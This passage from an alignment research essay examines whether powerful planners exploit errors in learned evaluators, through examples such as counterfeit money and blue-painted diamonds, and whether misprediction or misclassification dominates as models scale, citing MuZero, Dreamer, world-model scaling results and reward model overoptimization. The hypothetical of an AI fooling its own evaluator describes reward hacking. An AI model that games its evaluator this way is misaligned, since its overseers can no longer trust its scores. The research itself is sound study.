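Some alignment researchers think that no realistic head could withstand a sufficiently powerful search. They object to any design in which one part of a system proposes plans solely to get a high score from another part. The planner in such a design aims for a high estimate of the amount of diamond, and it pursues actual diamond only as long as that is the easiest way to get a high estimate. A wide enough search will find plans for which the estimate exceeds the actual amount. Making the head more intelligent might not help, because the planner is also improving and is searching for exactly the cases the head gets wrong.

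On this view, simple goals are hardly safer than complicated ones, because a planner gains as much by fooling the diamond detector as by fooling a detector of human happiness. The suggested alternative is an agent that uses evaluations to choose among a few plans, as people do, without searching for the highest-rated plan possible.

The main objection is that an agent learns which plans to propose from its past successes, so it may never propose the ones its head would misclassify. Suppose the head can't tell diamonds from a certain kind of fake, but the fakes require a completely different manufacturing process. If the agent's past successes all involved real diamonds, it will have learned to propose steps that lead to real diamonds. It has never had a reason to take the first step towards a fake, even though the head would score the fake highly.

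Image generation offers a comparison. Suppose a program samples 10,000 images from a network trained to produce natural images and keeps the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. Those five will probably show faces, because the network rarely generates the odd patterns that the detector wrongly scores as faces. A program that adjusted pixels directly to raise the score would be much more likely to find such patterns.

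In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was overrated, so a search over 1,000 plans had a 63 per cent chance of including at least one overrated plan. If a learned policy proposes the plans and makes overrated ones a hundred times rarer, that chance falls to 1 per cent. It returns to 63 per cent if the search covers 100,000 plans, which a more capable planner may have the computing power to do.

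The counterargument is that a capable planner needs original ideas. A system that can work out how to earn money by opening a restaurant or a printing shop can probably work out how to print counterfeit money. If its head scores counterfeits as real, printing them will look like an excellent plan because it costs little. A policy that learns from the head may also inherit its mistakes. If the head overrates blue diamonds, training will strengthen whatever leads the policy to them, and the policy may paint diamonds blue in a new environment where blue paint is available.

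Existing planners differ on this point. In experiments by He and colleagues, MuZero's policy network protected the search from errors in the learned model by steering it towards familiar moves. The cross-entropy planners for goal images have no such guide, and the one that Zholus and colleagues used samples its actions from a uniform distribution. Dreamer's actor is optimized at length against predicted scores, so it can pick up errors from both the dynamics model and the heads. The argument about search therefore applies to misprediction as much as to misclassification. Unless the dynamics model's rare mistakes disappear faster than the head's, the argument gives no reason to expect misclassification to dominate.

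### When the two components merge

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a system has a dynamics model and a head with separate jobs. Byrnes defended this assumption in the discussion of the essay, saying that the world model and the value function are separate data structures and that it matters that engineers know where each one is, what it does and how it learns. A reader objected that these labels are confusing, because the actor and critic would probably develop partial world models and some ability to plan, and information about values could leak into the main world model. Byrnes answered that the danger described in the essay doesn't depend on the names and arises even when each part does its normal job.

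Byrnes and the reader are both partly right. An engineer can replace MuZero's value head without touching its dynamics network, but that doesn't guarantee that the dynamics network only predicts and the value head only labels. Relabelling MuZero's predicted latents can move an error from one network to the other. If larger systems learned everything from reward, as MuZero does, there might be no fact about which error dominated. A consistency loss or a frozen encoder keeps the question meaningful, and Zholus and colleagues' models have a frozen encoder.

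### Prediction error at larger scale

Zholus and colleagues trained dynamics models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters. They measured prediction error by giving each model the start of an unfamiliar recording and the next nine actions, and comparing its predicted latents with the encodings of the real frames. If x is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest error that any model achieved follows the curve

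error = F + A · x^(α − γ ln x)

where F is a floor that more computing can't remove and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the larger ones to within about 0.001.

For real-robot recordings, this curve falls from about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to about 0.23 at 10²², and its floor is 0.22, so most of the possible improvement has already happened. Zholus and colleagues attribute this to their fixed collection of recordings and expect further progress to require a larger, more varied one. Training on longer imagined sequences and sharper images lowered the floor, so it isn't a permanent limit. Still, correcting predictions requires a continuing supply of new observations, and robot recordings are expensive.

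Better prediction usually brought better control. On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent and moved them to a new place in 27 per cent, compared with 60, 30 and 21 per cent for the model half its size. All the models share one encoder and one distance formula, so they all assign the same score c(z) to a given real outcome. The gains must therefore come from the dynamics models, which suggests that misprediction was still causing many failures in the smaller ones.

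A simulated task with an obstacle supports this reading. The robot had to move its hand around a kitchen appliance to reach a target. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters typically left the hand stuck on the wrong side. Larger models got around the appliance with the same distance formula, even though it favours the direct route and so seems to explain the smaller models' failures. The larger models could predict that a detour would end closer to the target, so the planner no longer had to rely on the distance to the target from points along the way.

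That result required training on imagined sequences of ten steps. When training used only two, a 300-million-parameter model did better on the task than a billion-parameter one, and success depended only weakly on the amount of computing. Lower average error therefore doesn't reliably produce better plans. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adjusting how strongly trained models' predictions respond. Models with about the same average error over five steps could differ in how often they succeeded. Min and colleagues likewise found that fixing the largest part of the prediction error often isn't what most improves the choice of plan.

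### The head's errors at larger scale

The best-known scaling results for heads come from language models. There, the reward model scores the answer itself, so no dynamics model has to predict an outcome, and all the error comes from the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers that scored well on the small models and scored those answers with the large one.

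As selection became stronger, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With best-of-n selection, the gain in true score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection had moved the answers from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training labels postponed the decline or made it milder, so heads also improve with scale.

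A larger language model gained less from the same optimization but didn't exploit the reward model more. This is evidence that a more capable optimizer doesn't always do more damage to a fixed head. However, the stand-in judge could label any answer easily and always applied the same standard. The experiment measured how well a head copies a judge, and it doesn't cover cases where the judge is mistaken, which are the ones that worry Wentworth.

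Neither line of work shows which error shrinks faster in a planner. Zholus and colleagues varied the dynamics model and kept the head fixed, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton had no dynamics model. Min and colleagues tracked both errors in one system, LeWorldModel on PushT, but over a single training run rather than across model sizes. In that run, misprediction remained a large part of the problem even after prediction error had fallen sharply. In contrast, Alrasheed and colleagues found that a much larger dynamics model didn't make latent distance a better guide to distant goals.

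Researchers could test directly in simulation whether misclassification becomes the dominant error by repeating Min and colleagues' matched-candidate test at each size of the models that Zholus and colleagues trained. If it does, the ranking by predicted latents should approach the ranking by realized latents as the models grow, while a gap remains between the ranking by realized latents and the physical result. Each model would have to supply its own candidates, because a better planner searches in different places and may find mistakes in the head that a weaker one never reaches.
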